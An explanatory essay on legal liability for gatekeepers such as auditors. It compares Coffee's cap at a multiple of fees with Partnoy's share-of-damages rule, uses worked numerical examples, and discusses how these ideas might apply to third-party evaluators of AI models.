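# Strict liability for gatekeepers capped at a multiple of their fees, and its use for AI evaluators

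## What gatekeeper liability is and why anyone would cap it

Gatekeeper liability is a third party's legal duty to pay for harm that its client caused and that the third party could have prevented. Company auditors are the usual example. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither led the misconduct nor gained most from it but might have been able to stop it. Some legal scholars have since argued that gatekeepers should pay even when they were careful, but only up to a legal limit, such as a multiple of the fees the client paid. The idea dates from the American accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, and lawyers now discuss whether it suits the organisations that test AI systems.

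### What a gatekeeper does

A gatekeeper is a third party who can prevent harm by withholding an approval, certificate or report that a client needs. For example, when a company wants to sell shares, its managers draw up financial statements that investors have no practical way to check, since they cannot count the goods in the warehouse or ring the company's bank. An auditor goes through the records, tests some of them against outside evidence, and signs an opinion on whether the statements give a fair picture. A listed company in the United States needs that signature before it can publish its annual report. An auditor who suspects fraud can therefore stop investors from buying on the strength of false accounts by refusing to sign, even without any power to punish the managers.

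An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI model or audits its developer, roughly as an auditor checks a company's accounts. The developer gives it access to a model, and it tries to find out what the model can do and how it might fail, then writes a report. If a regulator or a large customer requires a satisfactory report before the model goes into use, the evaluator can hold the model back by declining to give one. Otherwise, the evaluator is closer to an adviser. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) treats legally required AI audits as the exception and expects market pressure to be the more common reason for buying one.

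Langenbucher sorts the organizations that do this work into three groups. Established audit and law firms have added AI to their services. Specialist newcomers offer technical tests or check compliance with particular laws, but they have not had time to build much of a reputation. Public bodies and publicly accredited private firms certify AI systems against AI-specific laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

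Scholars disagree about how broadly to define "gatekeeper". *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) adopts a narrow definition from John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia: an intermediary with a reputation to lose, who verifies or certifies things for investors. Langenbucher notes that some writers include anyone who sells a product or service that a client needs in order to enter a market, which would cover internet providers and handgun makers. The narrow definition leaves out most AI evaluators, because the people who stand to lose from a bad evaluation are often users of the model, or strangers who have never dealt with its developer, rather than investors. The broad definition includes firms that never vouch for anything. A definition based on giving approval, and on the power to withhold it, covers both auditors and evaluators but excludes such firms.

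The client usually chooses the gatekeeper and pays it. In principle an auditor works for the shareholders, but Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, points out that a large company's shareholders are too scattered to hire or supervise anybody. Managers therefore hire and fire most gatekeepers, and in practice are the people gatekeepers have to please. AI developers likewise hire their auditors privately, at least when those auditors are established firms or newcomers. The developer that receives an unwelcome report therefore also decides whether to hire the evaluator again.

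### Strict and fault-based liability

The threat of paying damages might keep a gatekeeper honest in that position if reputation and professional pride do not. That threat can take two main legal forms.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the payer was careless. Suppose a finance director forges bank letters so well that no ordinary check would expose them. The auditor follows every professional standard and signs off on the accounts, and investors lose money when the fraud comes out. Under strict liability, the auditor has to pay for the investors' losses.

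Fault-based liability, which lawyers often call negligence, is a duty to pay only if care fell below a legal standard. The auditor in the example owes nothing under this rule, but it would owe damages if professional standards had required it to write to the bank directly and it had not done so. One form of fault-based liability is the due diligence defence, which lets a gatekeeper avoid paying by proving that it made a reasonable investigation.

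Under strict liability, a court has to establish that the accounts were false, that the auditor approved them and that investors lost money as a result. Under fault-based liability, it also has to decide what a competent auditor would have done. Langenbucher finds that neither the United States nor Germany has adopted strict liability of auditors towards investors, although both have had accounting scandals large enough to raise the question of whether they should.

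### Two demands on a liability rule

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that liability affects both whether people engage in an activity and how much care they take. A driver decides whether to drive and how fast, just as a gatekeeper decides whether to accept a client and how thoroughly to investigate.

A liability rule for gatekeepers has to make them careful and honest while leaving them willing to take the work. A careful gatekeeper isn't always honest, since an auditor may find a problem and sign anyway to keep the client. If no gatekeeper will take the work, nobody is protected, and where the law requires a gatekeeper's approval, honest clients have to shut down along with the rest. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) describes the same tension as a trade-off. More liability gives gatekeepers more reason to foil wrongdoing, but it also raises their prices, which can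 damage the market they serve.

An invented example shows how a rule can fail at either job. An auditor charges a client $1 million. A careful audit costs the auditor $800,000 and, for simplicity, a careless one costs nothing. If the auditor approves false accounts, investors lose $500 million. The chance of that is 3 per cent after a careless audit and 1 per cent after a careful one. The careful audit is worth having because, for $800,000, it cuts investors' expected loss from $15 million to $5 million.

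Suppose first that the auditor has no liability. Careful work then costs it $800,000 and saves it nothing in damages, while an auditor that signs without checking keeps the whole fee. Concern for its reputation may still deter it from doing that, but it has no legal reason to do the work.

Now suppose that liability is strict and unlimited, and that the auditor is rich enough to pay. It has a strong incentive to be careful, because care lowers its expected liability by $10 million. But even a careful auditor expects to pay $5 million in liability (1 per cent of $500 million), on top of the $800,000 that the audit costs. The fee is $1 million. Unless the client will pay at least $5.8 million for the same audit, even a careful and honest auditor will turn it away.

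### Judgment-proof gatekeepers

The second half of that example assumed an auditor with at least $500 million. Many gatekeepers have far less. A firm is judgment-proof if it is unable to pay the damages it owes, and the part that nobody can collect does not deter it. Suppose the firm has $5 million. A court judgment of $500 million would take everything it has, and so would a judgment of $5 million. The larger figure cannot frighten it more than the smaller one does. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard account of this, with the example of a person who owns $30,000 and treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. (Some lawyers keep the term for people with no assets whatever. Shavell applies it to anyone who cannot pay in full.)

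In the invented audit, a firm with only $5 million to lose values a 3 per cent chance of ruin at $150,000 and a 1 per cent chance at $50,000. Careful work would save it $100,000 and cost $800,000, so it will not do the work. It will still take the client, because the $1 million fee far exceeds its expected loss. Unlimited strict liability has therefore left the client with an auditor that cannot pay for the losses, after driving off one that could. Shavell concluded more generally that people with too few assets to cover the harm they might cause take too little care and engage too much in risky activities. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can never lose more than its $100 million.

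How much money a firm must have before the threat of liability makes it careful depends on the rule. For an auditor with $30 million, care under strict liability reduces the expected loss from $900,000 to $300,000, and that $600,000 saving is less than the cost of a careful audit. Under fault-based liability, a careful auditor owes nothing, so care saves the full $900,000 and the auditor takes it. Shavell proved more generally that fault-based liability begins to produce proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does. The proof assumes that courts set the standard of care at the right level and can tell who met it. That is a considerable assumption for auditing, and perhaps a larger one for testing AI models, where professional standards are still forming.

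A legal cap affects a firm's decisions much as having few assets would. Even a rich auditor will treat a loss of $500 million as a loss of $10 million if $10 million is the most it can owe. But legislators choose the cap, so they can look for a figure large enough to make care worthwhile and small enough for gatekeepers to bear, although such a figure may not exist for every kind of client.

### Notation

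Six letters stand for the quantities in these examples.

- F is the fee that the client pays the gatekeeper, which was $1 million.
- k is the fee multiple, the number by which one multiplies the client's fees to get the most that the gatekeeper can owe, so that a k of 10 and a fee of $1 million give a ceiling of $10 million.
- H is the size of the harm, which was $500 million.
- p is the probability of harm after the gatekeeper has approved, which was 1 per cent with careful work and 3 per cent without it.
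- q is the probability that a claimant establishes the gatekeeper's liability and collects the money.
- c is the cost of the gatekeeper's work, which was $800,000 for the careful audit.

The examples implicitly set q at 1, which means that every injured investor sues, wins and collects as much as the firm has or the law allows. In practice q is lower, because some harms are never discovered and some claims fail.

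### The audit failures of 2001 and 2002

On 2 December 2001 the energy company Enron, then the seventh largest public company in the United States, declared bankruptcy. It had kept billions of dollars of business off its books to make its finances look better than they were. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, some $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had helped design some of the transactions it then audited. Its staff voiced misgivings among themselves about Enron's accounting, but the firm accepted it. In March 2001 Enron asked Andersen to remove a senior partner, Carl Bass, from an oversight role on its account, and Andersen complied. The former chairman of Enron's audit committee later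 told a senator that auditors "would not last very long" if they admitted to being too close to management.

Enron's internal investigation concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in its audits. Andersen rejected this, and one of its managing partners called the investigation a self-review that protected Enron's leadership by shifting the blame (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). The Senate investigators, who had no stake in shifting the blame, faulted both the board and the auditor.

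A single bankruptcy proves little about auditors in general, and Coffee conceded in *Understanding Enron* that Enron was in most respects a peculiar case. But WorldCom, a telecommunications company, also failed spectacularly in the same period, and Fox notes that hundreds of companies had to restate their accounts. Coffee's explanation was that during the 1990s the liability gatekeepers could expect for going along with misbehaving managers fell, while the rewards rose.

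Until then, Partnoy writes, most scholars had trusted reputation to keep gatekeepers honest, on the theory that an auditor with many clients would not risk its name for one. The scandals made that hard to believe. Andersen did not survive them, and by 2004 only four major audit firms remained, leaving few to spare. Coffee proposed strict liability up to a multiple of the client's fees, and Partnoy proposed strict liability for a percentage of the damages that the client pays. Both proposals would have dropped the inquiry into fault, which Partnoy considered costly. Both also included a limit, because strict liability without one, Partnoy thought, would make gatekeeping unprofitable.

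## Coffee's cap at a multiple of fees and Partnoy's share of damages

### The auditor as insurer of the accounts it signs

Coffee (2004), in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform*, proposed making auditors insure investors against losses from false accounts. An auditor would cover these losses whether or not anyone could have foreseen them, but only up to a set limit. Partnoy, replying in the same journal, quotes Coffee's description of the arrangement as an insurance policy "capped at a realistic level".

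The cap is a multiple (k) of the highest annual revenue (F) that the auditor has recently received from the client, and k is 10 in the example. Suppose an auditor earned $4 million, $6 million and $5 million from a client over three years. The most it can owe is 10 times $6 million, or $60 million. If investors lose $20 million, it can owe them the full amount. If they lose $500 million, it owes $60 million and they have to seek the rest from others. Because the cap is based on the highest year, the auditor cannot lower it by cutting its fees once the accounts begin to look doubtful.

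The law would set this limit, and an auditor could not negotiate a lower one. As Partnoy reads the proposal, an auditor could promise to cover more, and buy insurance to match, if it thought this would win clients. Coffee would also allow indemnification, in which somebody else, such as the client, agrees to reimburse the auditor. That concession is risky. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy complained that investment banks rarely paid damages for securities fraud, partly because the companies whose securities they sold generally indemnified them. A bankrupt client's indemnity is worth little, so an indemnified auditor would still have to worry about the clients most likely to collapse, but it could worry less about the others.

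Coffee left lawyers out of the scheme. This may be partly because auditors work in a world that Coffee described as "relatively precise and rule bound" (quoted in Laby 2006, *Differentiating Gatekeepers*). A court can more easily establish that accounts were false than that legal advice was bad, although Laby adds that much of accounting is also a matter of judgement. For securities lawyers, Coffee (2003), in *The Attorney as Gatekeeper*, had instead suggested limited certification duties and standards of independence. Partnoy thought many of the arguments for strict liability also applied to lawyers. If lawyers remained liable only for fault, Partnoy expected them to argue that a misleading passage fell outside their part of the report, since the line between financial and other disclosures is blurry.

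### Why Coffee dropped fault and kept a limit

Coffee shared Partnoy's objection to the cost of proving fault. In 2001 Partnoy gave the example of Aurora Foods, whose managers had allegedly fooled their auditors at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) by disabling accounting software and creating a second set of books. Uncovering this would have been expensive for any gatekeeper, and arguing over whether the auditor should have uncovered it would have added to the expense. Partnoy thought neither expense would have done society much good. The due diligence defence also encourages gatekeepers to do work that mainly protects them in court.

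If a fraud is so well hidden that no sensible audit would have found it, holding the auditor strictly liable compensates investors but doesn't improve audits. The argument that strict liability makes auditors more careful therefore depends on frauds that a better audit would have caught.

Coffee tied the cap to fees because, according to Partnoy, he wanted the penalty an auditor could expect for going along with a fraud to exceed what it could expect to gain. The gain is largely the client's business, so a cap based on the client's fees rises with it. An auditor that earns $50 million a year from a client has far more reason to please it than one that earns $1 million, and under a fee multiple its maximum liability is also fifty times as high.

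The limit also protects the supply of auditors, which matters because only four large firms are left. Coffee imagined a company whose market value falls by $50 billion after accounting irregularities are discovered. An auditor liable for 10 per cent of that loss would owe $5 billion, which Coffee considered excessive as a deterrent. Paying it might also destroy the firm and leave only three. If liability were capped at ten times annual fees, an auditor that earned $50 million a year from the client would owe at most $500 million. Coffee also thought politicians would accept such a limit more readily.

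### Partnoy's share of the client's damages

Partnoy had proposed a rival rule three years earlier, in 2001. Under this share-of-damages rule, the gatekeeper owes a set percentage of what the client must pay, whatever the fee. The rule would cover investment banks, accountants and law firms involved in selling securities. They would lose their due diligence defence and become strictly liable for whatever the client paid investors in a settlement or judgment for securities fraud. A gatekeeper could limit that liability by agreeing a percentage with the client in advance and disclosing it. The law would set a minimum, perhaps between 1 and 5 per cent, or perhaps the gatekeeper's fee.

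Suppose a company and its auditor agree on 10 per cent as the auditor's share and publish the figure when the company sells shares. The accounts turn out to be false, investors sue the company, and it settles for $20 million. The auditor then owes $2 million. Each gatekeeper would be liable only for its own part of the work, so the company's lawyers would generally owe nothing for errors in the audited accounts. Partnoy suggested that parties wanting a more elaborate arrangement could agree on a deductible, or on different percentages for different layers of loss, as reinsurers do.

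The rule is attractive because the auditor's liability is easy to calculate once the client has settled, and because it grows with the client's. Partnoy also hoped that the published percentage would show investors how willing an auditor was to vouch for the accounts.

In the 2001 version, Partnoy measured the client's liability by the cash it actually paid. A bankrupt company may pay investors very little, and a gatekeeper liable for 10 per cent of that amount would pay even less. Yet in the 2004 reply, Partnoy gave as an advantage of gatekeeper liability that auditors would still have money after a fraud had used up most of the client's. Investors would benefit from that money only if the percentage applied to what the client owed, whether or not it could pay. Coffee's fee multiple avoids this problem because the limit depends on what the client paid its auditor before the collapse.

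### Whether auditors and clients should choose the limit

Coffee's main objection to letting auditors and clients set the percentage by contract was that they would set it too low. Partnoy quotes Coffee as saying that, with so few large firms, auditors were unlikely to "compete vigorously and accept liability significantly above any minimum required threshold".

Partnoy conceded that gatekeepers with a choice of liability standards had been very good at settling on the same one. But it was unclear whether they had done so through collusion or competition, and the same few firms could compete vigorously on price. Auditors might find it harder to avoid competing on the percentage of liability they accepted, which would appear in public documents, than on hourly rates or staffing, which clients do not disclose. Partnoy particularly wanted to give firms outside the big four a new way to compete,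 since a smaller firm could try to win clients by accepting a larger share of the clients' liability.

The judgment-proof problem weakens that hope. A small firm that accepts 20 per cent of a client's liability promises more than a large firm that accepts 5 per cent, but it may have less money to pay with. Insurance could help if the small firm can buy enough of it. Partnoy himself says there are few gatekeepers partly because each needs enough assets to make its word credible. Later experience in Britain suggests that the large firms are hard to challenge. Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, notes that the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) audited 97 per cent of the 350 largest companies on the London stock market. All 41 companies in the top 100 that had changed auditors since 2013 had chosen one of the four as the replacement. These companies had no published liability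 percentages to compare, so their choices don't test Partnoy's idea, but a new entrant would start well behind the Big Four.

Coffee also doubted that investors would pay attention to the percentage during a stock market bubble, when they find the details of financial statements too complex to follow. Partnoy replied that a single number is much easier to understand than pages of footnotes, and that a rule that works in calm periods is worth having even if nothing works in a bubble. Partnoy also granted that Coffee's fee multiple might work better in a bubble. Auditors' revenues tend to rise in a bubble's last stages, so their maximum liability would rise too, whether or not investors were paying attention.

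The most troublesome objection concerned the managers who hire the auditor. Coffee argued that a company has little reason to insist on a heavily liable auditor, because the auditor's contribution would not meaningfully reduce the company's own liability. Partnoy thought this depended on the bargain, since a company would pay less if its auditor agreed to bear a larger share. But managers themselves may prefer a low percentage, because an auditor with little to lose is easier to talk into risky accounting. Partnoy called this a more serious argument and gave it as the main reason for a legal minimum. Managers might even, in effect, bribe an auditor with high fees now and low liability later.

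Partnoy replied that unfaithful managers are a problem for every liability rule, and that nobody knew whether public disclosure would raise or lower the percentages. That is fair, but Coffee's rule deals with the bribe better, because every extra dollar in the auditor's fee can add ten dollars to its maximum liability. And if Coffee was right about managers, auditors would all end up at the legal minimum. Partnoy's rule would still work, but legislators would in practice have chosen the percentage, so Partnoy could no longer claim the advantage of having the market set it instead of regulators, who might get it wrong or forget to update it.

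### How much an auditor would owe

Partnoy's best reply to the $5 billion example was that a fall in a company's market value is a poor guide to what the company will pay. Partnoy cited American securities class actions, lawsuits that a few investors bring on behalf of many. The average settlement was $17 million in 2000, $14.7 million in 2001 and $24.3 million in 2002, and the median never exceeded $6.8 million. Coffee had used a different source with similar averages, so the two did not disagree about ordinary cases.

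Coffee and Partnoy disagreed about how much weight to give extraordinarily large settlements. The average for 2000 leaves out Cendant's $3.5 billion settlement, by far the largest until then. By Partnoy's figures, there were about 80 settlements that year, and including Cendant would raise the average to roughly $60 million. Partnoy expected some of the lawsuits then under way to end in even larger payments. Even so, the most aggressive estimates of total liability from the recent scandals were below $100 billion, and one law professor, Donald Langevoort, had estimated the bankers' part of it at $20 billion to $25 billion. Partnoy concluded that a 5 per cent share of such amounts would not have bankrupted the leading gatekeepers. Five per cent of Langevoort's estimate is about $1 billion, which looks bearable if several firms divide it. Five per cent of $100 billion is $5 billion, the sum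 that worried Coffee, though again no single firm would have paid it all.

Partnoy also denied that a fee multiple would be the milder rule. In a study of 1,240 American companies, annual fees averaged $1.3 million for auditing and $3.2 million for consulting. Ten times the audit fee is $13 million, and counting consulting adds another $32 million. Partnoy found these sums broadly similar to average settlements of $15 million to $25 million. The two rules would therefore differ more in which cases auditors paid for than in how much they paid on average.

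This comparison sets the most one auditor could owe against the client's entire settlement. Under Partnoy's rule, the auditor would owe only a percentage of that settlement. At 5 per cent of $15 million to $25 million, it would pay between $750,000 and $1.25 million, less than a tenth of Coffee's $13 million limit. The percentage would have to be 65 for the auditor to owe $13 million of a $20 million settlement.

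Two examples show how much the rules can differ. In the small fraud, a client that pays the average audit fee and nothing for consulting settles for $6 million, which is close to the median settlement. The large fraud combines two real cases. The client pays its auditor $52 million a year, as Enron paid Andersen in 2000, and settles for as much as Cendant did. For simplicity, the calculations under both rules use the settlement as the measure of investors' losses.

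| | Small fraud | Large fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Highest recent annual fees (F) | $1.3 million | $52 million |
| Client's settlement | $6 million | $3.5 billion |
| Most the auditor can owe under Coffee's rule (k = 10) | $6 million | $520 million |
| Auditor's bill at a 5 per cent share | $300,000 | $175 million |
| Auditor's bill at a 10 per cent share | $600,000 | $350 million |

In the table, Coffee's multiple is a ceiling, like the limit on an insurance policy. Partnoy sometimes writes as though it were a fixed sum. If it were, the auditor in the small fraud would owe $13 million, more than twice what investors lost.

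Even if Coffee's multiple is only a ceiling, the auditor can owe more under it than under Partnoy's percentage in both columns, and ten or twenty times as much in the small fraud, although Coffee's proposal was promoted as moderate. The auditor owes less under the fee multiple only when the damages are very large compared with the fees. For the client that pays $52 million a year, a 10 per cent share exceeds Coffee's limit once the settlement passes $5.2 billion. If the client had to pay $50 billion, the auditor would owe $5 billion under the percentage and $520 million under the multiple. Under Coffee's rule, auditors can therefore pay more for common frauds in return for protection against a ruinous one. Whether they need that protection depends on the chance of a settlement larger than any that had happened by 2004.

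In 2018, Coffee reports, a trial court ordered PwC to pay $625.3 million to the federal agency that insures bank deposits, for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama. The award did not depend on any multiple of fees. A cap of ten times annual fees would have allowed it only if the bank had paid PwC more than $62 million in a year. The same year, the Brazilian oil company Petrobras agreed to a $3 billion settlement with its investors. PwC added $50 million to avoid an appeal, although the judge had already dismissed the case against it. A 5 per cent share of $3 billion would have been $150 million. Neither case came near $5 billion, but the Colonial award shows that a court can order a single auditor to pay hundreds of millions without strict liability.

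Partnoy also objected that a fee multiple does not depend on the size of the harm, that revenue is hard to define and the right multiple hard to choose, and that an auditor could not charge a risky client more without increasing its own liability.

### Coffee's later turn to grades and shareholder votes

In the 2019 paper, which began as a speech to accountants in London, Coffee recommended different remedies and did not mention the 2004 proposal. The paper is mainly about Britain, where a string of audit scandals had led to calls to break up the Big Four, and much of its argument is about what could work in a country without American-style lawsuits.

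Coffee suspected that many auditors were giving managers the quick, deferential audits they often prefer. Investors cannot tell a good audit from a mediocre one, so an auditor gains little from being thorough and competes by keeping its costs down and its clients happy. As evidence of a problem, Coffee cited an international body of audit regulators whose members had found deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2017, down from 47 per cent in 2014. Coffee still thought the rate was too high, and compared it to a hospital finding errors in 40 per cent of its operations. Coffee acknowledged that the figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on how strict each regulator is and which audits it chooses to inspect.

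Reformers had usually blamed consulting work, which gives an auditor an extra reason to please a client. By 2019 Coffee thought this explanation was much weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, had barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Fees for non-audit work in the United States had since held steady at around 21 per cent of audit fees, whereas in the figures Partnoy used they were about two and a half times audit fees. A cap set at a multiple of fees would therefore now depend less on whether consulting fees are counted. Counting them more than tripled the cap in Partnoy's example, but would raise it by about a fifth at the newer ratio.

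The Big Four had meanwhile built up their consulting for companies they did not audit, until about 70 per cent of their revenue came from work other than auditing. Coffee worried that consultants would come to run the firms and see auditing as a low-margin business that deserved little investment. The evidence that a large consulting business harms audits is weak. Coffee cites a 2017 study by Ling Lei Lisic and colleagues, which found that audit firms with a higher proportion of consulting revenue did worse audits before Sarbanes-Oxley, but no significant link afterwards.

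Coffee's answer was to make auditors more accountable to investors, and lawsuits are one way of doing that. American investors can bring class actions that include everyone affected unless they opt out, and their lawyers can work for a share of the winnings. Britain, as Coffee describes it, had no such class action for these claims, forbade such fees and made the loser pay the winner's costs. Changing these rules would have needed an upheaval in the legal system, which Coffee expected British lawyers to resist. The American system produced much larger penalties, but Coffee left open whether they deterred auditors enough. The same obstacles would matter for the 2004 proposal. If investors cannot afford to sue, q in the notation used here would be low whatever the value of k, and making auditors liable without fault would achieve little.

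Coffee therefore turned to the regulator. Britain's Financial Reporting Council already inspected and graded audits, but its grades were so terse that investors learned little from them. Coffee wanted it to rate audits as excellent, satisfactory, deficient or failing, to explain the two lower grades, and to publish an auditor's grades for a particular client if they stayed poor for, say, three years. After repeated low grades, the client might have to change auditors, or the auditor might have to refund part of its fee, give up consulting or stop taking new audit clients for a time. The refund is much milder than the penalty Coffee proposed in 2004, since it takes back less than one year's fee instead of up to ten. Losing consulting could hurt the firms far more, because most of their revenue comes from work other than auditing. Coffee was reluctant to have the regulator withdraw an auditor's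 licence, because with only four large firms this could unsettle the whole market.

Grading depends on a regulator that is willing to give failing grades. Coffee had doubts about whether it would be, and warned of grade inflation and of a British preference for gentle, private reprimands. Auditors may also try to cheat, and the temptation grows as more depends on the grade. American prosecutors had charged several KPMG executives over alleged bribes to officials at the audit regulator in return for advance notice of which audits it would inspect. One of the executives had pleaded guilty by the time Coffee wrote.

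Coffee wanted shareholders to supply the rest of the pressure. He suggested letting holders of 10 per cent of a company's shares nominate a different auditor, whom the other shareholders could then vote in. Most large investment funds own too many companies to study each one, but there are so few big audit firms that a fund could form a view of them with little effort and apply it to all its holdings. Activist hedge funds might also target a badly graded auditor as part of a campaign for board seats. Shareholders do sometimes reject auditors. In May 2018, for example, shareholders of SIG, a troubled British building-products company, declined to reappoint Deloitte. Coffee doubted that another Big Four firm would stand against the existing auditor, because it would fear the same challenge at its own clients. He thought the challengers would more likely be smaller firms, and that this might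 be their only way to break into the market.

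## The case for relying on fault, reputation or immunity instead

Coffee and Partnoy wanted gatekeepers to be liable even when they had been careful. Many lawyers and economists think this is too strict. Some would hold gatekeepers liable only for careless work, and others would rely mainly on gatekeepers' fear of losing their reputation. For AI, two federal proposals of 2026 would protect licensed verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe.

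### Liability only for fault

The best-known due diligence defence is in section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933. A company that offers securities to the American public first files a registration statement, which describes its business and includes audited accounts. If the statement contained a serious error or omission when it took effect, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the investment banks that underwrote the sale, and any expert, such as an auditor, who agreed to be named as certifying part of it. The buyers don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. All of these defendants except the company can defend themselves by proving that they were careful.

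An auditor escapes liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and then reasonably believed the accounts were true. An underwriter has to prove the same about the parts that no expert certified, but for the audited accounts it only has to show that it neither believed them false nor had reasonable grounds to. Under the statute, the standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing their own property.

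*Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a leading early case, shows how the defence can fail. The auditor of a company that built bowling alleys had to check whether anything important had changed since the last audit. It gave the job to an accountant who had never held a senior role. The accountant spent about 20 hours on the review, asked the managers questions, and did nothing to verify their answers. The judge held the accountant only to the profession's own standards and found that the review fell short of them.

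Kraakman's 1986 article set four conditions for gatekeeper liability to succeed. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the misconduct. Gatekeepers must have too little private reason to stop it, but be able to stop it reliably. The law must also be able to make them look for it at a reasonable cost. The greatest advantage of fault-based liability is its lower cost. A gatekeeper can find out what the law expects, do it, and charge for it, without guessing how many of its clients are dishonest and good at hiding it.

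In the invented audit from the first section, a careful auditor under a fault rule spends $800,000 of its $1 million fee, owes nothing, and keeps $200,000. A careless one saves the $800,000 but expects to owe $15 million. An auditor that could pay that much will therefore be careful, and it won't need to raise its fee. Under unlimited strict liability, it would have to charge at least $5.8 million, the kind of price that Hamdani feared would drive out honest clients.

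All this depends on courts recognising careful work, usually after a disaster has made the warning signs look obvious. Even with a careful auditor, the expected loss in the example is $5 million (p times H). If courts wrongly blame the auditor in 4 per cent of the cases that go bad, its expected liability is $200,000, which eliminates its profit. At 10 per cent, it loses $300,000 on an average audit.

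Gatekeepers can also find it hard to know in advance whether they have done enough. The banks that underwrote WorldCom's bonds relied on accounts that Andersen had audited. In December 2004 a federal judge refused to clear them before trial, because a jury might find that they had ignored red flags in those accounts. JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks, settled for $2 billion the following March.

AI evaluators would have less guidance than accountants or bankers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits of large AI developers and directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the profession is still working these out. According to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the law would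 have private companies make highly subjective judgements about safety without clear national standards. If that is right, a court would have trouble deciding whether an evaluator had been careless.

Supporters of capped strict liability can answer that their rule is more predictable. With a fee multiple of 10, the careful auditor in the example expects to owe at most $100,000, whatever a court thinks of its work, and still makes a profit. But most of this predictability comes from the cap. If a legislature put the same $10 million limit on fault-based liability, the auditor would owe no more than $100,000 on average, even if courts always found it at fault. A limit that low also gives the auditor much less reason to be careful under either rule, and Shavell's comparison suggests that this problem is worse under strict liability.

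The case for dropping fault therefore needs reasons other than affordability. One is the cost of litigating fault, which Coffee and Partnoy both stressed. Another is that a young profession may set itself an easy standard, which courts then adopt, as the BarChris judge adopted the accountants' own standard.

Strict liability is hard to apply to AI evaluators because it's unclear what should trigger it. A court can usually establish that a company's accounts were materially false, but an evaluator that reports a low chance of disaster wasn't necessarily wrong if disaster follows. The law would have to make the evaluator pay because harm occurred after it gave its approval, even if everything in its report was correct.

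### Reputation and contract

Victor Goldberg (1988), in *Accountable Accountants*, questioned whether investors need a right to sue auditors. A company pays for an audit because investors will pay more for its shares if they trust its accounts. It therefore has a reason to choose an auditor that investors trust, and the auditor has a reason to deserve that trust. If investors wanted a stronger guarantee, the company could buy one from the auditor by contract. Stephen Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, likewise drew on certifiers that people use voluntarily, and proposed that gatekeepers should be able to tailor their own liability.

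American judges have also accepted the older theory that an auditor with many clients would not risk its reputation for one of them. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that an auditor had knowingly gone along with a bank's fraud. The court reasoned partly that the firm would lose far more than two years of audit fees if people thought it covered up for clients.

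In the invented audit, careless work saves the auditor $800,000 and raises the chance of a scandal by two percentage points, from 1 to 3 per cent. Concern for its reputation will lead the auditor to work carefully, without any threat of damages, if a scandal would cost it more than $40 million in profit, because 2 per cent of $40 million is $800,000. A firm with 200 such clients makes $40 million a year from careful audits, at $200,000 each, so the prospect of losing little more than a year's profit is enough. A firm with five clients makes $1 million a year, so it would have to lose more than 40 years' profit, and no scandal could cost it that much.

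Coffee and Partnoy replied that even a large firm may rationally risk its reputation if the rewards are immediate and the punishment is unlikely or far off. Coffee attributed the falling risk of punishment in the 1990s to changes in the law. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits against those who merely aid a securities fraud. The next year Congress made fraud suits harder to bring and limited most defendants' liability to their own share of the damages.

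A firm's interests may also differ from its partners'. A partner whose career depends on one large client gets most of the benefit of keeping that client, while thousands of colleagues share the damage to the firm's name. If all the leading firms are equally lax, clients may not leave even after a scandal.

Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) gives another reason for doubt, which matters more when the law requires a gatekeeper's approval. Partnoy argued that credit rating agencies kept their customers partly because regulations gave their ratings legal force. Borrowers were buying what Partnoy called a regulatory licence, and the agencies could keep selling it even if investors learned little from the ratings. A developer that must hire a licensed verifier might likewise care more about the licence than about the verifier's reputation.

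Andersen's collapse is mixed evidence for relying on reputation. Clients left the firm in large numbers in 2002, which suggests that losing its reputation can destroy even a very large firm. But prosecutors also indicted Andersen that March for obstructing the Enron investigation, which gave clients another reason to leave. And the risk of collapse had not stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

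Capping liability at a multiple of fees helps where reputation is weakest, with the largest clients. The firm has the most money at stake on those clients, so it has a reason to watch the partners in charge of them. This matters for AI evaluators, who have few potential customers at the frontier and so cannot spread their reputation over hundreds of clients. Contracts are also less useful for AI than for company accounts. Investors who distrust an auditor can pay less for the shares, but strangers harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack had no deal with anyone whose terms they could have adjusted.

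Strict liability may weaken reputation in one respect, though. When a court finds a gatekeeper negligent, other clients learn that it did bad work. They learn less when a gatekeeper pays under strict liability, because careful gatekeepers sometimes have to pay too.

### Protection from lawsuits for a young field

The argument for immunity begins with the fear of being sued, even when not at fault. A fault-based rule lets a careful verifier win its case, but the legal costs may ruin a small organisation before then. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors usually have far less capital than AI developers or insurers, and may face liability out of proportion to their fees and their contribution to the harm. Auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent check would be most valuable.

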